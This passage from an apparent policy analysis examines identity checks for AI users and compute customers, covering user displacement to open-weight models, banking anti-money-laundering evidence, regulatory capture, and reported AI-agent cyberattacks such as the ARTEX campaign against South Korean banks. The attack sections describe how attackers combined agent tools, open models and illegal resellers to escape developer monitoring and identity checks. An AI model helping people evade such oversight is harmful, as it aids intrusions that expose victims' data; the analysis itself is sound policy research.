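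A fall in activity can also overstate how many real customers have left. The exchange IDEX introduced identity checks in July 2019, and *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) notes that this coincided with less wash trading, in which traders buy from themselves to make a market look busy. Checks make it harder to run the many accounts that wash trading requires. An AI company could similarly misread its own figures. If someone with 20 free accounts verifies one and abandons the rest, the company has 19 fewer accounts but the same number of users.

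*Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) reports that five exchanges with a New York license, which requires customer checks, handled only 0.8% of reported cryptocurrency trading. That share is a poor measure of how many users the checks drove away. Unregulated exchanges reported a great deal of fake trading, known as wash trading, so the licensed exchanges' true share was higher. Many customers of the unregulated exchanges had also never used a licensed one.

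Binance, the largest exchange, had a very different experience from ShapeShift. In August 2021, after weeks of pressure from regulators, it announced stricter customer checks with immediate effect (Sandor and Wilson, 2021, *Crypto exchange Binance tightens money-laundering checks as regulatory pressure mounts*). That November its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said it had lost only 3% of its users, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site.

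Zhao had an obvious interest in reporting a low number, and the 3% who left may have done more than 3% of the trading. He later said a headline claiming the checks had cost Binance millions in revenue was "completely wrong". The checks may also have been easier to avoid than the announcement suggested, since Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. Even so, a low figure is plausible. Binance had many traders, so it could fill orders quickly and at good prices. Smaller rivals could not match this, so Binance's customers had a large A.

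The leading AI developers currently resemble Binance more than Pornhub, because their models are better than those available without an identity check and many customers have built tools and habits around them. If every user had to show a document, a loss of several percent would fit this evidence better than a loss of half. This rough estimate assumes that the leading models stay several months ahead of open-weight models. If open-weight models caught up, the pornography sites would be a better comparison.

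### Customers who rent compute

A compute customer who wants to avoid an identity check has to rent from a foreign cloud, find a smaller provider with looser checks, or buy chips, because there is no substitute to download.

Egan and Heim warned that if the US alone required customer identification, American providers would become less attractive and customers who value privacy highly would move to countries with lighter rules. They wrote that this could erode American leadership in compute and AI, though they saw it mainly as a long-term danger. They recommended that the US persuade other countries to adopt matching rules.

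In the short term, large customers have few places to go. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. American technology companies own most of them, and only a minority contain AI chips. Developers also want thousands of chips in one connected cluster, because training slows when they are far apart, so a dozen small providers would be a poor replacement for a large one. In 2023, chips were so scarce that customers had to request them well in advance.

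An identity check would add little for customers who rent computing power for training runs. They already negotiate with a sales team, which may check that they can pay, and a review would cost very little compared with their rent. A customer would not move a training run abroad to avoid that small burden, although a company that wants to keep a project secret might.

Whether users could avoid the rule by moving to a foreign cloud depends on how the government writes it. A French company with its own data center could have ignored the 2024 proposal, but under the November chip rule it has to find out whether a large customer has a Chinese parent, as a company in Virginia does. A customer without a Chinese parent gains nothing by moving, and one with a Chinese parent would need a data center that uses non-American chips or stays below the threshold.

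Buying chips is practical only for customers with steady needs. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, 760 H100s cost $19 million, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost that much in about 17 months. A company that expects to use the chips for three years might therefore buy them, and then no compute provider would check its identity.

Customers for small servers, by contrast, can leave easily. Thousands of companies around the world rent out servers for a few dollars a month, and a competent user can move a website in an afternoon. Someone who pays $60 a year has little reason to accept a $45 burden when a foreign host offers nearly the same service. A rule without a threshold, such as the 2024 proposal, would therefore have pushed out mostly small foreign customers, few of whom would have been training AI models.

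The business that SemiAnalysis counted as delayed or cancelled since November is poor evidence that identification rules would push users elsewhere, because many of those customers could not legally continue without a license.

### Who gains when users leave

Compliance costs favor large companies over small ones, but every company that checks customers' identities also loses some of those customers. Whether incumbents gain overall depends on which effect is larger.

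Suppose a large developer of closed models has 10 million users and several small ones share another million. The small developers can't afford to comply with a new identity rule, so they close, and 60% of their users move to the large one. It gains 600,000 users, but the identity check also drives some of its original users to models that don't require one. If 6% of them leave, the loss equals the gain. In the earlier example, 7% left when the gap was three months, which would give the large developer a net loss of 100,000 users. When the gap was six months, 5% left, which would give it a net gain of 100,000.

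The margin is narrow only because of the numbers chosen, but the direction of the effect holds generally. A large capability gap between the incumbent's models and open-weight models entrenches the incumbent, because its users stay while its small competitors struggle with the cost of compliance. A rule that covers hosts of open-weight models also entrenches the incumbent, since small hosts then have to pay for compliance too. If the gap is small and the hosts are exempt, the incumbent loses more customers to them than it gains from competitors that shut down.

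Small developers of closed models do badly in both cases. They pay more per customer for the checks, and their models are often no better than the best open-weight ones, so users have little reason to show a passport to use them. These developers might do better to publish their weights and charge for hosting or support, if the rule doesn't cover hosts.

The established companies also have different interests. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from closed models. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that both were preparing to sell shares at valuations that depend on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative. Nvidia is expanding its own family of open models because it expects them to increase demand for its chips. Amazon publishes Ergo's weights and rents out servers. If a customer drops Claude and rents Amazon's chips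 to run Kimi, Anthropic loses revenue but Amazon may gain some.

Chinese developers would gain users because they make most of the strongest open-weight models, but they might not gain much revenue. An American host can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers and, depending on the license, keep most or all of what the customer pays. An American who leaves ChatGPT over an identity check could therefore switch to a Chinese model and still be an American company's customer.

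## Whether displacement defeats the purpose of the rules

If an identity check drives away 5% of a chatbot company's users, the effect on safety depends on who those users are. Someone who plans to break into a hospital's computers has more reason to avoid the check than someone who dislikes sending a passport scan, because the check increases the first person's risk of prison.

Suppose a service has 100 million lawful users and 10,000 who would commit a serious violation. The company starts checking everyone's identity, and 5% of the lawful users and 80% of the violators leave. It loses just over 5% of its users, but it would have lost just under 5% if every violator had stayed. The company therefore can't tell from its usage figures whether the violators left.

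Violators who move elsewhere may still be less dangerous than before. They might lose weeks setting up another model, settle for a weaker one, pay a reseller's markup or make a mistake that helps investigators. The remaining safety benefit depends on how much of this happens.

### When a check can backfire

A developer can monitor requests and ban attackers without knowing their names, but it can no longer monitor anyone who leaves. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model to attack a company. The developer stops 30% of them by monitoring their requests, and 10% of the other 700 succeed, so there are 70 successful attacks.

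Now the developer adds an identity check. Of the 1,000, 800 move to a model that nobody monitors. The developer stops half of the 200 who stay, and 10% of the remaining 100 succeed, which makes 10 attacks. The total depends on how well the unchecked model works for the 800 who left:

| Success rate with the unchecked model | Attacks by those who left | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 32 | 42 |
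| 7.5% | 60 | 70 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 |
| 12% | 96 | 106 |

On these invented figures, the check prevents attacks only if the unchecked model is less than three-quarters as useful to an attacker as the checked one. The example leaves out people who give up altogether. If 100 of the 800 gave up, the total in the third row would fall to 80, which is still higher than the total without the check.

The last row is possible because an attacker may prefer a less capable model that refuses less. An identity check is therefore more likely to help when it controls access to a version with fewer safeguards, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, than when it covers everyone who uses the public version.

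### The dispute over banking's results

Banks have checked their customers for decades, but their experience doesn't provide a good estimate of how much crime the checks prevent. The best-known critique is Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that criminals take in $3 trillion a year and that authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar that authorities intercept.

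Other estimates of the share intercepted are similarly low. According to Ledger Insights, Pol has also estimated that 99.95% of criminal money gets through, while United Nations statistics based on 2009 data put the figure at about 99.8%. The estimates of the share intercepted therefore range from 0.05% to about 0.2%, or at most about $2 in every $1,000.

Pol acknowledges that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings "cannot be definitive". Nobody can observe criminals' total income, so researchers have to estimate it.

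Even an accurate interception rate would leave out the crime that the rules deter. If the rules prevent 5% of the crime that would otherwise take place, criminals would make about $3.16 trillion a year without them. The rules would then be preventing about $158 billion of that, more than 50 times what authorities intercept. To match $300 billion in compliance costs, they would have to prevent about 9%. The interception figures can't show whether the true share is 9%, 1% or zero. They also leave out what criminals pay launderers, which reduces the profit from crime. *Uncomfortable truths?*, which found the system "almost completely ineffective", used the interception rate only as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness.

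Conviction counts are no better, because a high number could mean either that police are catching more launderers or that more people are laundering money, as IFC Review's *A look at 20 years of anti money laundering* points out. Governments also evaluate one another's systems, but Pol cites Levi, Reuter and Halliday's (2018) complaint that these reviews hardly resemble what researchers call an evaluation, which tests how well a policy achieves its goals.

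Neither supporters nor opponents of customer identification for AI can therefore use the banking evidence, including the 0.1% figure, to prove whether identification prevents crime. But $300 billion a year is a lot to spend on a benefit that nobody has measured.

### Penalties, reports and split transactions

American banks' currency reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was penalized in 1985, probably because banks had learned that the government might punish them for not reporting, rather than because customers had suddenly started bringing in far more cash. A regulator that judged an AI identity rule by the number of reports it received could likewise end up measuring companies' fear of penalties instead of the amount of misuse.

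Customers who split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 threshold hid the size of the total but created a pattern that bank clerks could notice. Someone with $95,000 in cash had to make at least ten deposits instead of one, and each gave a clerk another chance to notice. Congress made such splitting a crime in 1986, so prosecutors could charge a customer for it even if the money came from a legal source. A threshold can therefore produce evidence against people who try to avoid it, if someone is looking for the pattern. But a shop that deposits its takings every day can produce a similar pattern, so investigators also have to rule out many honest customers.

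How well splitting works depends on what the customer is buying. Ten deposits of $9,500 are worth as much as one of $95,000. A hacker may also lose little by dividing a project into small requests and sending them to several AI companies, none of which sees the whole plan. A customer who splits a large training run loses much more, because training slows when the chips are far apart.

### What Britain's cybersecurity agency found

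On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers used programs that direct AI agents to search a network for weaknesses and break in. Security teams had built these programs to test their own defenses. The agency said attackers combined these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

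Attackers can use either source of access without showing the model's developer an identity document. Open-weight models don't require an account, and customers of illegal resellers use accounts in other people's names. The finding is therefore strong evidence that identity checks at the leading AI companies would not alone keep hackers from using AI.

It is much weaker evidence that such checks drove the attackers to these alternatives. The attackers may have chosen open models because they were cheap or refused fewer requests. The NCSC's word "cheap" is also a reason to doubt that displacement will make attacks much more expensive.

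The attacks were not especially sophisticated. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers using known weaknesses, and the agency said their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on a large scale. They were also "noisy", meaning easy for defenders to detect, though Martin reports that the agency warned future tools might be stealthier. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

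A hacker doesn't need the best model for attacks like these. Keeping someone on a six-month-old model does little good if that model can already find unsecured systems.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, one attacker obtained and combined these tools to steal customer data from several South Korean financial companies. At least nine banks reported attacks or were named as targets in local media, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). The breaches reportedly exposed data on at least 68,000 people (Smalley, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026).

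The American security company CrowdStrike traced the campaign to servers the attacker controlled and published its findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a free program for testing network security that a Chinese engineer had posted online. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so it has to connect to one. According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), the attacker's copy ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

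Anthropic's role is less clear. Claims Journal reports that the attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data. But Claude Code can run other companies' models, as it did here. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that published accounts do not identify the model used in the remaining sessions. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

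CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. So even someone who uses a Chinese developer's model may not run it on their own computer, and a reseller could have kept records. An identity rule that covered hosts and resellers might have reached this customer, but only if the reseller complied and operated where a government would enforce the rule. A stricter check at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have affected the main part of the operation.

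The attacker left folders containing records of the AI sessions open on the internet. In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied an age, an education and a location in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike concluded that the details probably belonged to the attacker, a 26-year-old. When Reuters called a phone number from the report, the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

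Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the suspect "was hiding behind nothing at all". That may be true of this attacker, but investigators can't count on the next one being so careless, and CrowdStrike's report came after the data had been taken. A developer that served the same person directly would have had the requests on its own servers and might have spotted the attack in progress. It would have done so mostly through monitoring, though the name on the account, if real, would have helped afterwards.

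At the end of October, CrowdStrike described a second campaign in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). VAPOR PANDA, its name for an espionage group, attacked several high-value targets using ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model. So both attackers combined models from different companies. A developer that bans such a user removes one part of the operation, which the user can replace. But the attackers' use of a second model may mean that DeepSeek's could not do everything they needed.

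### What developers can still do

Some users with something to hide do not switch to other services. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators were using ChatGPT even though OpenAI does not serve either country and free alternatives were available. Anthropic and OpenAI also say they have caught Chinese companies copying their models. According to Avis, they detected the copying broadly by watching for suspicious patterns of use.

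A company can detect such patterns without knowing anyone's name. Identity checks mainly help it keep banned users out, and they are less useful when a user has a false or borrowed identity. Many stolen document scans are on sale, so the name on a banned account could belong to a victim of identity theft.

Developers of open tools can also respond to misuse, but often too late. The engineer behind ARTEX announced on October 8 that the public would get no more versions or support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The project's page then disappeared, but people who already had a copy could keep using it. Nearly seven weeks later, the NCSC still named ARTEX as the attack tool getting the most attention.

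An open-weight developer has more influence over its model before release than after. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That doubled the model's failure rate, but the released model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

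Anyone with the weights can also train a model further, so a skilled group might restore some of what Moonshot left out. That takes time and money, and many attackers would not bother. If every open-weight developer made similar cuts, people who avoided identity checks would have weaker hacking tools, and the checks on closed models would give more protection. If one capable developer refused, attackers could use its model instead, which could undo much of this benefit.

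### Which aims survive displacement

Displacement weakens oversight of large training runs the least. A customer who needs thousands of connected chips has few other providers to choose from and can't download a substitute. Egan and Heim note that the computation used in training has grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, faster than hardware has become cheaper. Frontier developers therefore still need very large clusters, even though each chip does more. The government could also use the records to check whether leading developers keep their voluntary safety commitments. Most of these developers are well-known companies that could not easily disappear. The rules would mainly miss companies and governments that train models on their own chips.

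Slowing access to the newest capabilities works until open-weight models catch up. In October, they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Defenders have to use that time. If a new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, a software company with vetted access can look for and repair them before most attackers have a comparable tool. Each new closed model starts another delay, but the delay for any one capability is temporary. Illegal resale can also cut it to almost nothing for people who buy access that way.

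Tracing works for some of the people who stay, including those who act on impulse, are careless or need a capability they can't find elsewhere. A developer that finds a serious threat in their requests can give the police a name as well as the requests. This can justify checking a small number of high-risk users even if the most careful criminals have left. It is a weaker reason to check everyone, since investigators would never look for most of the people identified.

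Displacement does the most damage to the aim of keeping AI away from ordinary hackers. These hackers can do much of their work with models that anyone can already download, and no new rule can recall those copies. The 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers had a similar weakness, because a hacker who needs only one small server can rent it in another country.

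## Whether large firms shape the rules to their advantage

Large AI companies could benefit from an identity rule even if it did little to stop hackers. They can afford compliance more easily than smaller competitors can, and they have the staff to help write the rules. Critics therefore suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to benefit themselves at the public's expense. Economists have explained why companies might do this, but AI companies have taken mixed positions on these rules.

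### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry would usually prefer limits on new competitors to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new companies that would take a share of it. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive if they had not had to share it with every new refinery.

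The official reason for the quota was national defense, since the country would need its own oil in a war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits from restricting imports. When a government passes over a cheaper way to achieve its stated purpose, that purpose may not be its only reason.

Industries also seek protection from substitutes. In Stigler's example, butter producers want to suppress margarine. Developers of closed models have a similar reason to dislike open-weight ones.

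Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads specialized in long hauls, which trucks could not easily take over. All three relationships were statistically significant for the smaller, four-wheel trucks. The limits seem to have reflected public concern about damage to roads as well as the interests of farmers and railroads.

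Stigler's theory does not predict that the largest companies always win. Small refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now associate it with him.

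### Raising rivals' costs

A large company may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare raising competitors' costs with cutting prices to drive them out. Price cuts lose money immediately and may never pay off, while higher costs quickly make a competitor sell less, so the large company can raise its price or win customers even if no competitor closes. They also note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the large company.

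Their model shows when this pays. Suppose a rule adds m to what smaller companies spend on serving one more customer, and those companies have a share k of the market. Let d be the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and s the percentage by which the smaller companies would expand. If the large company keeps the same number of customers, the market price rises by:

m / (1 + d / (k × s))

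The large company gains if this is more than the increase in its own average cost.

In an earlier example, a small firm paid a verification company $5 per check, while a firm with 10 million customers paid $3.06 per customer for its own system. Suppose the small firms have 40% of the market and s is 2. The result then depends on how easily customers leave:

| Fall in demand when the price rises by 1% | Rise in market price | Large company's gain or loss per customer |
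|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4.00 | $0.94 gain |
| 0.5% | $3.08 | $0.02 gain |
| 1% | $2.22 | $0.84 loss |
| 3% | $1.05 | $2.01 loss |

A large AI company would gain from a customer identification rule only if few customers could switch to something the rule didn't cover, such as an open-weight model. It would have more reason to support a rule that covered those models too.

The small firm's fixed costs do not appear in the formula, because it pays them whether or not it serves one more customer. These costs help the large firm only if they make competitors close or keep new ones from starting.

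### Moral and commercial supporters

Few politicians would defend a rule by saying it makes a large company richer, but Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how such rules win support. In his illustration, which the Independent Institute recounts, Baptists supported restrictions on alcohol because they believed drinking was wrong, and bootleggers did so because the restrictions raised their incomes. According to a passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle had concluded that industry and labor want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses". A carefully written rule can provide this protection while seeming to serve only the public.

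The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting people who fear AI disasters as the Baptists and AI executives who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. Companies that check identity documents could also be bootleggers, since identity rules would increase their sales. But such an alliance can form behind a good rule as easily as a bad one.

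### Three questions for a suspected case

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation consistently directed away from the public interest and toward the industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Under this definition, a rule that helps an industry is not enough to show capture. Engstrom (2013) objects that applying the usual definition requires deciding what the public interest is, and therefore judging what the policy would otherwise have been. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the purpose Congress wrote into the law can serve as the standard, and that capture ranges from weak to strong.

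These theories suggest three questions to ask about an AI identity rule:

- Did the companies that gain from it press for it? Without this, the government may simply have favored them for its own reasons.
- Does it burden their rivals more than safety needs? Stigler's comparison with a cheaper tool helps here, because some extra cost to small firms may be unavoidable.
- Does it exempt the companies that asked for it? An exemption lets them raise their rivals' costs without raising their own.

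A yes to all three would make a strong case. A yes to only one has several innocent explanations.

### What the large companies have asked for

Microsoft's *Governing AI* blueprint (May 2023) proposed licenses for the most capable AI models and for the data centers that run them, and called for customer identification. Microsoft would probably have found the system easier to comply with than a newcomer would, because it already ran large data centers and had lawyers to apply for licenses, though the blueprint did not exempt it.

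A year later, when the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on all foreign cloud customers, Microsoft objected that some of the data collection was burdensome. Self-interest could explain both positions. Identifying a few customers of the most capable models would cost Microsoft little, whereas the department's proposal covered a great many small accounts. But someone concerned only with the dangers of advanced AI might also prefer the narrower rule.

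Other large cloud companies do not seem to have treated identity checks as a useful barrier. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of a $180 billion market for rented computing infrastructure. But an earlier attempt to write the rules stalled early in the Biden administration amid industry pushback. If these companies had expected the checks to protect their share, they would have had reason to support the rules. Allison and Triolo also expected the 2024 proposal to survive complaints from industry and allied governments. It apparently never became final, but the change of administration makes it hard to tell how much lobbying contributed.

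The heads of Google and OpenAI both asked for more AI regulation in 2023. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that such regulation could entrench their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that the most capable models should need a license, but that the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects. By March 2025, OpenAI was asking the White House to override state AI laws and rely on voluntary cooperation with developers. A company trying to use licensing as a barrier would be unlikely to change course unless it had decided that licensing would hurt it more than its competitors.

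Large firms made a clearer attempt to shift a burden in Europe. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and others urged the European Union to regulate the companies that build products on general-purpose models rather than the models' developers. That would have moved much of the cost from the developers to these companies, many of which are small. An identity rule could shift costs in the same way if it required a startup to check its users but exempted the supplier of its model.

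### Disputes over chip exports

The companies' positions on who may buy AI chips also closely match their interests. In 2025, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep the AI Diffusion Rule and reduce the number of chips that buyers in many countries could get without a license. Anthropic sells no chips, and tighter limits would have hindered some of its foreign competitors. Nvidia, which sells chips, opposed the rule. Google told the White House that the rule placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies.

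In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Both companies buy many chips, so they would have gained from getting the first offer. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defense legislation.

These positions show that large technology companies do not form a single bloc, though none is direct evidence about identity checks. A rule that makes Nvidia's customers prove who they are may help an American cloud company while reducing Nvidia's sales.

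### Why American companies are exempt in five countries

The November 2026 chip rule gives American companies an explicit advantage in the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where it added a license requirement. Advanced chips can be shipped there without a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the US and the exporter files reports.

Suppose an American company and a Malaysian one each order 2,000 H100s for data centers in Malaysia. If the Malaysian company's license takes four months, the American company can rent out its chips while the Malaysian company waits. At $2 per chip-hour, the wait delays about $11.5 million in revenue, and the Malaysian company's customers may sign contracts elsewhere.

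A reasonable security argument supports the exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the license requirement to stop buyers from passing chips on. An American parent company has assets and executives that US courts can reach, and the reports show where its chips went. A small foreign company that closed after reselling its chips would be much harder to pursue.

The exclusion also appears to leave in place the separate control on supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. An American-owned data center in Malaysia would therefore need a license to supply them at that scale, just as a Malaysian-owned one would. If the drafters had only wanted to help American cloud companies, they could have exempted them from that control too.

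Security is a weaker explanation for why the exclusion covers only American companies. A Japanese cloud company with a long record and strict controls needs a license to bring chips into Singapore, while an American startup with little experience does not. Stigler would ask whether a less burdensome tool was available, and one was. The Bureau could have exempted any company, wherever its headquarters, that let it inspect the data center and track the chips. In 2024, it set up a similar program to approve foreign data centers in advance. Inspections take staff and time, however, so officials may have preferred the headquarters test because it was simpler to administer.

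Industrial policy is another possible explanation. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it said the US was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". That goal does not fully explain the exclusion either, because a Malaysian company that buys Nvidia chips is also adopting American technology. The exclusion favors American ownership of data centers as well as American chips.

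It is unclear whether American cloud companies asked for any of this. The Bureau did not collect public comments before the rule took effect, so there are no earlier comments to check. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The exclusion therefore exempts American companies and burdens some rivals more than security seems to require. It would put a competitor in Kuala Lumpur at a disadvantage whether or not the American companies pressed for it. But without evidence that they did, the exclusion looks more like a government favoring its own country's firms than like capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

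### Opponents have interests too

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's objections to identity checks also match the commercial interests of its members, who would have reason to complain even about a well-designed rule.

The same applies to Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups that would have to comply, including Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models. In 2025, his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose stricter AI regulation. A startup investor and an executive at one of the largest AI companies were therefore on the same side, although a simple theory of entrenchment predicts that they would disagree.

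French experts told President Emmanuel Macron that American plans to identify cloud customers could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo think the objection may partly reflect the influence of Mistral, which Macron listened to. They also find the worries about privacy and trade secrets understandable.

Open-source supporters have made a similar argument about competition. In 2023, Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness, which warned that the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. The signatories included academics with less money at stake as well as people who worked for companies that benefit from open models, so their agreement is somewhat better evidence than a company's own filing.

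*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the income of many established groups outside the technology industry, including lawyers, media companies and healthcare providers. A hospital association might support strict identity checks partly to keep patients from using a medical chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. Limiting AI companies' influence would not remove pressure from these groups.

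### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favored some goals over others, rather than to strict rules that keep out competitors. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed impressions, and the interviews did not measure whether any company changed a particular rule.

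If the experts are right, a captured identity rule might be very lenient. It could require little more than the checks OpenAI and Anthropic already perform, while making both companies look well regulated.

Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites, argues that AI might be vulnerable to regulatory capture because of rapid innovation, the industry's better information and the concentration of resources in a few companies. An official who wants to set a threshold on computing power, for example, may have to ask a large developer how much its next model will use. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies' own safety practices can steer regulators toward voluntary standards the industry controls. Identity checks that companies adopt before any law requires them could have that effect, even if the companies did not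 intend it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on the evidence regulators receive through public comments, cites Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). That study examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that businesses that commented influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. But it compared businesses with everyone else, so it doesn't show which businesses would prevail in a dispute over identity checks, where there are businesses on both sides.

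Researchers more broadly have also moved away from Stigler's strongest claim. Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". They reject the idea that powerful companies inevitably buy regulators and always defeat the public interest.

### When a useful rule also helps large companies

Drug regulation shows how a rule can protect the public and also favor large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes Sam Peltzman's argument that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective much more easily than small ones. Few people would abolish the tests for that reason. Likewise, an identity check that prevented a biological attack could be worth having even if it put several small AI companies out of business.

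Banks have also tried to reduce their own identification duties, although compliance costs burden large banks less. In 2017, The Clearing House, an association owned by large commercial banks, called for a law that would make companies report their beneficial owners to the government, which would have spared banks some of the work. A large bank that valued these duties mainly as a barrier to competitors would have less reason to shed them, though it might still want to if the savings were worth more than the protection.

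### How to tell capture from honest agreement

A large company's support for an identity rule is weak evidence that the rule mainly protects large companies if the company would also have supported a justified rule. Suppose half of proposed identity rules mainly protect large companies and the other half are justified, and that large companies support 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. Then 57% of the rules they support would be protective, only slightly more than the 50% among all proposed rules.

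Positions that cost a company money reveal more about its motives. Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies, although it also wanted to keep its technology from competitors. A similar test would be whether a large developer accepts monitoring of models it trains in its own data centers. If it supported checks on rented compute but opposed equivalent records for its own compute, the case for capture would be stronger.

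A company's position on exempting small providers could also help show whether it is seeking an advantage. Exempting them from a rule about frontier training runs would reduce safety only slightly. A large company that opposed this exemption would need a reason other than safety, and protecting its market share would be an obvious one. Opposing an exemption from a rule about hacking would be less suspicious.

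Drafts, meeting records and emails could show whether officials added a clause after a company asked for it, and whether independent experts had recommended the same thing. Comments to the Bureau may show who wants to keep the exclusion in the five countries, but not who proposed it. Licensing data would be more useful. If secure Japanese and Malaysian companies get their licenses within days, the exclusion mainly saves paperwork. If they wait months, and American-owned data centers lose track of chips as often as theirs, security would be a poor explanation for the difference.

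## Design choices that limit the side effects

Laws that require identity checks can have very different side effects depending on whom they cover. One might cover 50 companies that each rent thousands of chips, while another might cover everyone with a chatbot account. Lawmakers also choose what each check involves, who may carry it out and what happens to a provider that makes a mistake. Most choices that reduce side effects also make a rule somewhat easier to evade.

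### Thresholds, and why they age

A threshold exempts everyone below a set size from identity checks. It limits most of the side effects at once, because people who are exempt can't fail a check or leave to avoid one.

A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that training computation was doubling every six to 12 months. A company that trained with a sixteenth of GPT-4's computation that year and doubled its use at the same pace would reach GPT-4's level after four doublings, between 2025 and 2027.

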